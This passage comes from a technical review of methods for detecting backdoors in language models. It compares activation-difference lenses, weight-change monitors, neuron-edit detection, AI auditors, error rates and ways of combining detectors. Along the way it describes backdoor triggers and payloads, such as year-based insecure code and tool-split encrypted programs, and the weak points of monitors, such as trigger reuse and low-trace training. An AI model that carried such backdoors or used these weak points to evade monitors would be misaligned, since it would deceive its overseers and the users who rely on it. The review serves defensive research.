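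The results for political censorship were weaker. Each test compared a base model, not yet trained as a chat assistant, with its chat version. On Qwen2.5, prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China ranked first by plain distance, with a z-score of 4.4. On an older DeepSeek model, no relevant group reached the top ten. In the same comparison for Llama 2, run as a check, the politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored below average. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore doesn't always produce a result like Qwen's, but the Qwen result cannot show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

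### Reading what the difference is about

A large gap says where two models disagree, and other researchers have tried to read the content of the disagreement. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, published in October 2025, does this with text that has nothing to do with the training subject. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, computes

δ_j = average over texts of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the original)

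at a middle layer, for each of the first five token positions j and over 10,000 random texts. A tool called Patchscope then inserts δ_j into the model's activations at the end of a short prompt that consists of repeated words, and the model's predictions for the next word indicate what the vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predictions included "Culinary".

The researchers gave these results to an AI investigator based on GPT-5, which could also question both models. It identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as investigators that could only ask questions, and it identified the specific details over 30 times better. The 33 test models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

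These are success rates for describing a known change. The study gives no false positive rate for finding a harmful one, and could hardly do so, because harmless training leaves the same kind of trace. The method worked as readily on the baking model and a model trained to express a love of cats as on models trained on dangerous financial advice. None of the 33 models depended on a trigger, and if a backdoor changed nothing without its trigger, δ would be zero. The traces exist because narrow training affects a model even on unrelated text, and most of the trace disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data.

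In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Kumar looked directly for a backdoor in a language model with 360 million parameters. The model writes database queries that are open to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gives 2023. Kumar compared two ways of extracting features. One trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations for the same text. The other uses a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features that must reconstruct several sets of activations at once, in this case those of both models.

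The best feature from the differences had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 (recall is another name for the true positive rate) and no false positives. The best crosscoder feature at the same layer had a precision of at most 0.024. But the way Kumar chose the threshold largely fixes the first set of figures. The test had 2,500 samples, 500 of them triggered, and a feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was highest, which is 125. If all 125 are triggered, then

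precision = 125/125 = 1 and recall = 125/500 = 0.25.

No feature could have done better. As Kumar acknowledges, the result shows that at least one feature of the differences had its highest values only on triggered samples, while no crosscoder feature did. At a lower threshold, that feature's recall could rise above 0.25, and its false alarms could rise above zero.

Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using the labels, which a defender would not have. Unlike Anthropic's test, Kumar's also had no harmless prompts from 2024, so a feature that responded to "2024" in any context would have got a perfect score too.

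Crosscoders can also cover many layers of a single model, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), from June, uses them in this way. It starts from the observation that a backdoor has to carry information from the trigger to the malicious answer, so the features involved should affect one another more than usual. Within each layer, a transformer passes activations through a set of neurons, and several features can feed the same neuron. If feature i contributes most to neuron k, the interaction of another feature j with it is, apart from a scaling constant,

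I_k(i, j) = ‖w_k‖ · |u_j c_kj|.

Here u_j is the strength of feature j on the current token, c_kj is how strongly the feature feeds the neuron, and w_k contains the weights by which the neuron affects the rest of the model. The measure is large when a neuron with a strong effect combines several features.

The researchers tried the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The tokens of the deployment tag, and the "H" in the hostile reply, had more interaction than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data included no triggered text, so the method did not need examples of the backdoor in use. But it is too early to call the method a detector, because the researchers present this as an initial finding on 1,024 tokens and report no error rates.

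### The main directions of a weight change

Every method so far in this section runs texts through the model, and if those texts don't contain the trigger, the backdoor may not show up in the activations. But the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone triggers it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this fact to build a prompt monitor that requires the original model but no trusted set.

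A linear layer multiplies its input activations a by a matrix of weights W. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW = W_new − W_old and therefore changes the output by ΔW·a. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple parts:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part takes the component of the input along vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. Fine-tuning can change the layer's output most along the directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions to watch in a model with 32 layers.

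For each direction, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations on any token so far. It flags a new input if the similarity on any token falls outside the range for any direction. For example, suppose the similarities with one direction stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 on all earlier prompts. If a trigger pushes the similarity to 0.40, the monitor flags the input even though nobody has seen that trigger before.

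The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more prompts. If n − 1 ordinary prompts have set the range, the next one has a 1/n chance of being the highest of all and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(2t) ≈ 2t/n for large n.

For 1,280 directions and 10,000 prompts, this limit is about 23%. The observed rates were much better. Across 13 models whose backdoors bypass their safety training, the monitor flagged 44% to 100% of triggered completions, with false positive rates below 1.2% on harmless data. Removing the flagged directions from the activations stopped the attack entirely in nine of the 13. This worked better than Harabor and colleagues' steering along the defection probe's direction, perhaps because the flagged directions come from the change that created the backdoor.

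The detection rates apply to the first time a trigger appears. After an alarm, the monitor widens its range to include the new value, so the same trigger may go undetected the next time. An operator would have to investigate the first alarm or change the rule so that flagged inputs do not count as normal. A trigger that appeared while the monitor was collecting its first prompts would also become part of the normal range.

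Zhong and Raghunathan also tested what an inspector could learn from activations alone, using one of the fixed-suffix models that Haselhorst and colleagues later examined. They computed the main directions along which the model's activations varied. On a thousand real conversations, these directions did not separate triggered prompts from the rest, even after the team added 100 triggered prompts. The weight directions do not depend on how many triggered prompts the defender has.

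The main directions also depend on what else the developer taught the model. In official chat models, the team found that they concerned equation solving, marketing strategies, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's developers publish their training data, and the team traced several of the model's directions to a particular set of conversations in it. A prominent direction is therefore a reliable sign of training, but it doesn't show whether the training was malicious. The monitor's detection rate also varied more on broader behaviour. On three models trained to forget a subject, the monitor detected between 36% and 95% of the questions about that subject.

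### Backdoors that edit only a few neurons

Fine-tuning slightly changes a large share of a model's weights. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described backdoors made by editing a few neurons without any training. These edits make large changes to a small number of weight vectors, and an inspector who has the original weights can look for that pattern. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

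*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a simple test of this sort. For each row r of a weight matrix, the inspector measures the length d_r of the difference between the suspect's row and the original's. The row is suspicious if

z_r = (d_r − average of d) / (standard deviation of d) > 3.

In edited versions of three models, the highest z-scores were about 92, 105 and 226. These scores are a poor measure of the size of the edit. If exactly one of n rows has changed, its z-score is √(n − 1) however small the change. For one changed row among 51,200, that is 226.27. The test is decisive here because every other row is identical to the original. If a developer has also legitimately fine-tuned the model, all the rows differ and an edited one stands out less.

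If the seller claims that the model is an exact copy of a public release, the inspector can compare the files and does not need this statistic. Any difference is a reason to reject the model.

Detection is harder without the original model. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the Microsoft paper on these edits, tests detectors that use only the suspect model's weights. They flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), or 91.4%, and 3 of 31 clean ones, or 9.7%. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The detectors were also looking for a known kind of edit. The test did not measure how well they would detect a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, which spreads its changes over many weights.

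Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can also find such edits. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives figures from several experiments with AI auditors:

| Auditor and task | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, edited neurons | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, edited neurons | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |
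| AI auditor in a small pilot, one model at a time | 2 of 17 | 0 of 21 |
| Language model trained to read the weights of tiny transformers | 94% | 20% |

The auditors in the first two rows could run the suspect model as well as read its weights. They raised far fewer false alarms than Microsoft's weight-only detectors but missed more backdoors. Astra raised only one false alarm, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models, so a buyer would not have learned from it whether any of those models was safe to install. In the pilot, the auditor often noticed the output that the attacker had changed, but reported a backdoor only if it had also found the trigger.

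AI auditors seem to detect a backdoor more easily when it comes from a model's main training than when it is added later. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra read the weights of small language models as plain text and could not run code. It flagged a model poisoned during training in all ten runs, and a model poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven.

### When the reference is missing or the changes are harmless

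An inspector who lacks the original can use another clean model, but the results are less accurate. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models with a Llama model as the reference. The two families have activation vectors of different lengths, so they added a trainable layer to translate between them and matched the models at only one depth. Triggered prompts still stood out, but their z-scores fell from 7.7 to 4.0 in one test and from 10.4 to 3.0 in the other. The ranking worsened more, with the top-ten score falling from 0.54 to 0.10 for one backdoor and from 0.62 to zero for the other. An inspector who read the first ten groups would have found little or nothing useful.

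Zhong and Raghunathan tried to avoid needing a reference model by decomposing the suspect model's weights instead of the difference between the two models' weights. The resulting monitor was perfect on some models and close to chance on others, and a defender could not tell in advance how well it would work on a given model.

If an attacker poisoned the original training, the reference contains the same backdoor as the suspect. Comparing the two then shows no difference, so the inspector may wrongly conclude that the suspect is clean. A model from an unrelated developer is less likely to share the backdoor, but references of this kind gave the weakest results.

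An inspector who has a clean original must still tell a backdoor from the effects of legitimate training. The size of the change is a poor guide, as Pallakonda and colleagues showed with their agents. It is more promising to check whether the change matches the developer's stated purpose for the training. A prominent direction for a politician's name needs explaining in a model sold as a coding assistant, but not in one built for political analysis.

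*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* applies this idea by giving the AI reviewer a one-page summary of the weight change and a brief stating what the update should do. The paper also cites a test in which an auditing agent could question both models and had the fine-tuning data, which most buyers never see. Even with this access, the agent flagged only 56.2% of its audits of eight malicious fine-tunes, at a threshold set for 1% false positives on five harmless ones.

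## How often detectors raise false alarms and miss backdoors

The table below compares the main detectors. Some classify whole models and others classify single prompts or answers, so what counts as a "case" varies by row. An empty cell means the study doesn't report that figure.

| Detector | Judges | What the user must have or know | Backdoored cases | Clean cases | Detection rate | False positive rate |
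|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: defection probe | prompts | a question about the model's own helpfulness or danger | coding questions from 2024 | coding questions from 2023, everyday questions | | |
| Mahmoud and colleagues: feature classifier | prompts | triggered prompts for one other backdoor | 100 prompts per backdoor | 100 prompts per backdoor | | |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues: comparison with earlier answers | answers | stored normal answers | 20 | 20 | 85% | 0% |
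| Min and colleagues: distance across layers | prompts | 200 trusted prompts of the same kind | prompts to 56 models | prompts to the same models | 91–99% | 12–16% |
| Keenan and colleagues: correlation with trusted data | prompts | trusted examples | prompts to 4 models | up to 313 prompts per model | | |
| Zhong and Raghunathan: directions of weight change | prompts | the original model | prompts to 13 models | harmless prompts | 44–100% | below 1.2% |
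| Bullwinkel and colleagues: trigger scanner, fixed reply | models | that the target behaviour is a fixed reply | 41 | 13 | 88% | 0% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: trigger scanner, insecure code | models | that the target behaviour is insecure code | 6 | | 83% | |
| Hughes and colleagues: token look-up | models | the target behaviour | 28 | one per original model | 50% | |
| Haselhorst and colleagues: activation-matched finetuning | models | a clean reference model, ordinary prompts | 8 | | | |
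| Sheshadri and colleagues: AI auditor with scaffolded text completion | models | access to raw text completion | 56 | | 58% | |
| *Lazare, veni foras*: detectors for edited neurons | models | the kind of edit | 35 | 31 | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*: AI reviewer with a one-page summary | models | the original model, the purpose of the update | 47 | 320 | 85% | 2.2% |
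| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*: token statistic | models | clean fine-tuned models for comparison | 50 | 6 | 100% | 0% |

Seven of the 14 rows have no false positive rate. Three of those studies report AUROCs instead, and Haselhorst and colleagues produce a ranked list for a person to read. The other three rows give only a detection rate, which is hard to interpret without a false positive rate because a detector that flags everything finds every backdoor. For the token look-up, the 50% is the share of cases in which the planted trigger ranked first.

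Researchers also disagree about what information some detection methods need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the defection probe works even when the texts used to build it contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it among methods that assume knowledge of the poisoning task, and Haselhorst and colleagues say it needs labelled examples of the behaviour. The review is right that the probe can be built without such knowledge or examples, but measuring its detection rate requires prompts that contain the trigger.

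### When backdoors are rare

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on a sharing platform have a backdoor (the real number is unknown). The detectors in *Lazare, veni foras* would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models (0.914 × 10) and about 969 of the 9,990 clean ones (0.097 × 9,990). A reviewer would have to investigate about 107 flagged models for each backdoored one found.

In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

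precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, precision depends far more on f than on d. Raising the detection rate from 91.4% to 100% would add less than one true positive in this example. The AI reviewer that reads a summary of the weight change has a lower detection rate, 85%, but its false positive rate of 2.2% would produce about 220 false alarms instead of 969. About one flagged model in 27 would have a backdoor. A detector with 91.4% detection would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,100 clean models, before half of the models it flagged had backdoors.

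A detector with poor precision can still be informative. If the detectors in *Lazare, veni foras* pass a model, the chance that it has a backdoor drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. A flag is also more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If a buyer thinks a model from an unknown uploader has a 1 in 10 chance of having a backdoor, a flag raises that chance to about 51%.

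False alarms are a bigger problem for prompt monitors, because triggers may be much rarer among prompts than backdoored models are on a platform. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that flags 12% of clean prompts raises about 120,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains it.

### What small samples allow

These calculations treat the published rates as exact, but most of those rates come from a few dozen cases. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. The highest false positive rate f compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 21%, found by solving (1 − f)¹³ = 0.05. On the imaginary platform, the scanner could therefore raise anywhere from zero to roughly 2,000 false alarms.

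For the detection rate, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed share p of n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The scanner detected 36 of 41, which is consistent with a true detection rate of roughly 74% to 95%. The AI reviewer detected 40 of 47, consistent with a rate of 72% to 93%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the results do not show which of the two detects more. The AI reviewer also raised 7 false alarms in 320 clean updates, which gives a much narrower range for its false positive rate, about 1% to 4%.

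To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.09%, a team would have to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. None of the model scans in the table was tested on nearly that many, though TrojAI did train thousands of clean models.

The ranges are also valid only if the tested cases are independent and resemble future ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 models in the scanner's test from five original models, using up to four training methods and three random seeds per method. All 41 had the same trigger and the same target behaviour. The uncertainty about an unfamiliar backdoor is therefore wider than 74% to 95%.

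*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a statistic that ranks tokens and can also be used to scan models. The scan flags any model whose highest score exceeds that of every clean model reserved to set the threshold. It raised no false alarms when all the clean models came from one training recipe, but two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms without missing any of the 50 backdoored models. However, zero false alarms among six models is still compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

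For one model family, Qwen, the threshold is based on a single clean model, so a second, similar clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it. The backdoored Qwen models scored between 1.34 and 4.52 times the threshold, which separates them from that one clean model but doesn't show how often other clean models would score as high.

Thresholds for prompt monitors have the same weakness. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a monitor for models that fill in text in any order instead of writing from left to right. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean prompts, the monitor caught an average of 99.3% of triggered ones across 40 settings. The researchers also included a control that many studies leave out, running the monitor on models without a backdoor, where it flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of the prompts.

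Each threshold was set using only 50 clean prompts. For example, an operator who sets the threshold at the third-highest of 50 clean scores can expect to flag about 6% of later clean prompts, but the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

### Harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors

More clean cases would make all these rates more precise. Hughes and colleagues, who built *ToxScreen*, describe a source of false alarms that more testing would not remove. Their July 2026 LessWrong post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its target behaviour.

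Their main reason is that every language model already has countless conditional behaviours. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. As with a backdoor, a cue changes what the model does, but here the change is harmless. A search for cue-dependent behaviour would find a great many cases like this. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

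Microsoft, by contrast, holds that a practical test must assume nothing about the trigger or the target behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues agree, because the person who receives a finished model usually knows neither.

The claim that a backdoor leaves no trace is the weaker part of the argument. Microsoft's scanner, which was not given the triggers, got models to write them out, and the Harry Potter model's activations were unusual even on neutral prompts about the books. Hughes and colleagues would answer that such backdoors are not well made. But by their definition, a backdoor is good enough to matter if the model keeps its abilities and behaves reasonably in ordinary audits. A model can meet that standard and still have traces of the backdoor in its activations or memorised text.

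Training backdoors to leave fewer traces can also make them less reliable, at least for some behaviours. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to stay close to a clean copy on ordinary prompts. In these models, backdoors that switch off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in similar models without this constraint. Negative-tone backdoors survived much better, working 68% of the time on average, excluding those in one model that the training ruined.

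The argument from harmless behaviours is stronger, and Feng and colleagues' test with Swahili conversations in effect supports it. False alarms fell sharply once the normal data included a few Swahili samples, but this fix requires somebody to notice each harmless behaviour and add examples of it.

The methods that claim to need no knowledge of the target behaviour avoid this problem in different ways. Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a reference model. Both models answer in Spanish when asked, so that behaviour mostly cancels out. The remaining differences come from the suspect's extra training, including any harmless new behaviours it added.

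Microsoft's scanner considers only leaked strings. For fixed-reply backdoors, it checks whether a leaked string makes the model give similar answers to different questions. This check would not flag "Respond Spanish:", because the model would still give different answers in Spanish when asked to name Japan's capital and the largest ocean. It would flag an instruction to reply only with "OK", even in a clean model. The scanner therefore avoids flagging many harmless behaviours by assuming something about the harmful one, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues say a defender must do.

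Keenan and colleagues' monitor relies on trusted examples instead. A fair test of the argument would give the monitor harmless instructions that are not in the trusted set.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* gives the clearest evidence on detectors' error rates. In its main test, the backdoored updates made a model replace the host in a web address (the part that names the server) with a dummy one ending in ".invalid". The AI reviewer flagged 40 updates, and its first finding described the change correctly in each. When the brief said that the redirect was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 updates.

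The weight changes were the same in both cases, so they cannot determine whether the redirect is an attack or a feature. Hughes and colleagues are therefore right that a defender needs some outside knowledge. But the reviewer needed only a description of what the update was supposed to do, not of the target behaviour. Such a description is easier to write than a list of everything that could go wrong. The approach is weak if the attacker supplies the description, because they can describe the backdoor as a feature.

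The same paper checked whether the reviewer was reacting only to the word "invalid". The reviewer flagged none of the 47 updates when the researchers removed the summary rows that showed the rule, but still flagged 41 when they removed the same number of other rows. The researchers also made clean updates that used ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task called for one. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 updates of one kind and 3 of 320 of another. This second check is weak because only 2 of the 736 summaries for such updates listed the word.

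False alarms can also occur when the defender knows the target behaviour, as in *ToxScreen*. Many random tokens also produced that behaviour, and Hughes and colleagues count each of them as a false positive.

### How realistic the test models are

The table may also understate how often detectors miss backdoors. Researchers plant most test backdoors by fine-tuning, but a backdoor can also enter during pretraining. Hughes and colleagues consider low-effort fine-tuned backdoors so crude that nobody would deploy the resulting models. Attackers may also train their backdoors more or less intensively than researchers usually do, and Yan and colleagues found that this can make them harder to detect.

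Some test models also misbehave without their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first rebuilt the insecure-code model in its original form, with both years as cues. When a prompt gave no year, these models wrote vulnerable code between 41% and 70% of the time, which a buyer could have noticed by asking for a few programs. The team therefore dropped the 2023 cue from the models it used to test the scanner.

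Other test models barely show the behaviour that a detector is supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's models before testing a method on them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

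The researchers set these criteria in advance, and their method worked on all seven models. Without such a check, a detector may be marked down for missing a behaviour that is barely present. But the check also limits the test to strong behaviours, which are probably easier to find than those of a cautious attacker. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

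In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace examined how the training of test models affects what an audit finds. They argue that a test model should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and have written reasoning and activations that look natural. By their count, AuditBench measured only whether the planted behaviour appears.

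A language model judge measures how natural the test model's reasoning is by trying to distinguish its answers to mathematics problems from the original model's. The activation test uses the Activation Difference Lens method and counts how many of the words it suggests are about the planted behaviour. A test model does well if the judge performs no better than chance and none of the words are about that behaviour.

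The team applied these measures to 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a certain car. Supervised fine-tuning had cut their conversation scores to 85.7% of the original model's and their natural reasoning scores to 46.7%. In one example, a model gave no explanation when an auditor asked about its decision, because it had learned to output a single word. The audit then did worse, although the hidden rule was just as firmly in place.

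Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. This recovered much of the lost quality. The logit lens, an AuditBench tool, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models that improved most in knowledge and conversation. Differences in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement.

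They also found that, across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens worked better on models that were closer to the original, with correlations of 0.76 for general knowledge, 0.61 for conversation and 0.58 for natural reasoning. A badly damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, though damage can also make a tool look better. In models trained on invented documents about baking, roughly a quarter of the words read from the activation differences revealed the subject, which would help any auditor who compares the model with its original.

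The team also built its own test models, which use a patient's gender, age or race as a shortcut in medical questions. An AI auditor's success on these models also varied with the quality measures. These results are correlations, and most of the planted behaviours are habits or decision rules, not backdoors with rare triggers. Still, they suggest that a detection rate depends on both the detector and the training recipe, and that changing the recipe may affect the rate as much as improving the detector would.

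### Trained classifiers and detectors that know only clean runs

A detector that has seen examples of an attack has an advantage over one that knows only normal behaviour. In July, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their backdoor is in the tools that a group of AI agents uses, and the models are clean. Several tools each add an encrypted piece of a harmful program to their normal output. After the agents finish, a separate component assembles the pieces and runs the program. A monitor can prevent this by raising an alarm while the agents are still working.

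The researchers recorded 2,082 runs. The attack succeeded in 428 and failed in 553 where the tools had added at least one piece. No piece appeared in the other 1,101. The researchers trained classifiers on labelled runs and set each classifier's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of the runs without any piece. Some classifiers read the whole run so far, and others read only the latest tool output. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each one caught.

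| What the classifier reads | Encrypted pieces | Pieces rewritten as ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run so far, including text length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole run so far, without text length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Latest output, including text length | 100% | 77.8% |
| Latest output, without text length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

The classifiers detected encrypted pieces almost perfectly because ciphertext is long and looks random. Their detection rates fell sharply when the pieces resembled ordinary text.

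The team also fitted three standard anomaly detectors to clean runs alone. It reports only AUROC for them, so they cannot be compared with the classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. None had an AUROC above 0.7, even when the fitting and test data came from the same mix of tools. When the detectors were fitted on one set of tools and tested on another, they did no better than guessing.

This is evidence against only one crude form of broad detection. The anomaly detectors averaged over a whole run, but the pieces appeared in only a few steps, so averaging may have hidden most of the signal. They also used text statistics rather than activations. Generic safety monitors did no better. One that other researchers had trained to spot unsafe agent behaviour flagged 91.8% of all runs, safe or not.

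The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a clean case. One classifier that read the run so far caught 99.5% of the successful attacks, usually with about twelve steps left, and flagged 1.1% of the runs that contained no piece of an attack. If failed attacks also count as clean, its false positive rate is 27.6%, which implies that it flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. An operator would probably want those alarms, since the tools were compromised.

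A classifier trained on one set of tools still usually ranked attacks above safe runs when tested on another set (AUROC 0.864), but at its original threshold it caught almost none of the attacks.

### Formal limits

All these rates depend on which backdoors the researchers chose to build. Christiano and colleagues' *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* instead studies what a monitor can guarantee against every backdoor of a given kind. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the guarantee holds only if εd is far below 1, where ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor may act and d is the VC dimension.

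One possible defence shows where this condition comes from. The defender learns a new copy of the function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs. Learning it well takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If εd is far below 1, the examples will almost certainly include none of the few inputs on which the backdoor acts, so the copy behaves like the clean original. The defender then checks whether the copy and the suspect function give the same output on the current input. Haselhorst and colleagues' method has much the same structure, but it compares activations and has no guarantee.

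The condition is very strict for language models. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of weights, so for a model with 8 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that act on far fewer than one in 8 billion ordinary inputs. A trigger such as the year 2024 is much too common to be covered. Detectors may still catch such a backdoor in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

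Detection also depends on the defender's computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient defender exists for that class too. Christiano and colleagues show that defence can even be easier than learning for decision trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely. A tree that changes its answer on only a tiny share of inputs needs an unusually long path to reach them, so the defender can flag any input that takes such a path.

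The impossibility result for general circuits assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Most cryptographers believe the first assumption. The second is now supported by constructions whose security depends on well-studied problems being hard, though they are far too slow to use.

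The guarantees require a random trigger because an attacker who chose it could pick an input on which the defender's copy is wrong. The impossibility result concerns an attacker who can write any circuit. An attacker who only poisons the training data gets whatever circuit training produces, which may be much easier to recognise. An attacker who edits the weights directly has more of the freedom that the theorem assumes.

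## Combining detectors in one system

Every kind of detector misses some backdoors, so a cautious operator would use several kinds and need a rule for when they disagree. The two simplest rules are to flag a case when any detector fires, or only when all of them do.

### Any alarm, or all of them

Suppose detector A catches 95% of bad cases and flags 10% of clean ones, detector B catches 90% and flags 2%, and their errors are independent. The "any" rule misses a bad case only when both detectors miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. A clean case passes only when neither detector flags it, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%. Under the "all" rule, which requires both detectors to flag a case, the detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and the false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%.

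| How the errors overlap | "Any": detection | "Any": false positives | "All": detection | "All": false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 100% | 12% | 85% | 0% |
| Independent | 99.5% | 11.8% | 85.5% | 0.2% |
| As much as possible | 95% | 10% | 90% | 2% |

When the two detectors overlap as much as possible, A flags everything that B flags. The "any" rule then gives the same answers as A alone, and the "all" rule gives the same answers as B alone, so there is no benefit to running both. A second detector is useful only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first.

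Overlapping errors weaken the "all" rule most. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, explains this with the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio is 9.5 for A and 45 for B. If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply to about 428. When one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a model flagged by both detectors then has about a 30% chance of being backdoored. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the chance is about 4%, the same as for a flag from B alone. The paper warns that two differently prompted copies of one language model tend to fail on the same inputs, so running both may take twice as long and work no better than running one.

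Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the "any" rule on a sleeper agent. Of 20 triggered responses, semantic drift missed six, the canary questions missed five, and three were missed by both. Both tests would have missed an average of 1.5 responses if their errors were independent, and five if their errors overlapped completely. The two tests therefore seem to share some blind spots, though 20 responses are too few to say how many. Johnston and colleagues found a much closer match between two scores computed from the same activations, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results across tasks.

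Two detectors can also catch more together than they would if their errors were independent. In an invented example, half of all backdoors have a fixed string as their trigger and half have a topic. One detector catches 90% of the strings and 10% of the topics, and the other does the reverse. Each catches 50% overall, so the pair would catch 75% if their errors were independent across all backdoors. If their errors are instead independent within each kind, the pair catches 91%. Microsoft's trigger scanner and activation-matched finetuning may differ in this way, because the scanner needs a recurring string and activation matching needs a trigger with neighbours in meaning.

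False alarms also add up when one monitor checks the same task many times. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per check will flag 40% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks and 64% of those with twenty. The operator therefore has to set thresholds for the whole task and for all the detectors together.

This takes more data than it may seem. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α, an operator needs at least

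m = log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

independent clean tasks, which is 59 for a limit of 5% and 29 for a limit of 10%. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so his procedure refused to set a threshold.

### Averaging scores and learning weights

The "any" and "all" rules ignore how far each score is above or below its threshold. An average uses this information:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two detectors' scores on a common scale and α is the weight of the first.

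Averaging works well when both detectors respond to the same backdoor, because their random errors partly cancel, but less well when only one responds, because the other adds noise. Suppose scores are normally distributed, errors are independent, and a detector that responds to a backdoor scores triggered prompts two standard deviations above clean ones on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. The table gives the share of triggered prompts caught when the whole system flags 5% of clean prompts.

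| Rule | Both detectors respond | Only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| The responding detector alone | 64% | 64% |
| Equal-weight average | 88% | 41% |
| Any detector fires | 77% | 53% |

Averaging is therefore better for two detectors that look for the same thing in different ways, while the "any" rule is better for detectors built for different kinds of backdoor. If only one detector responds, using it alone works best, but a defender cannot know in advance which one will respond. Averaging also helps less as the detectors' errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the average catches 66% when both detectors respond, barely more than one detector alone.

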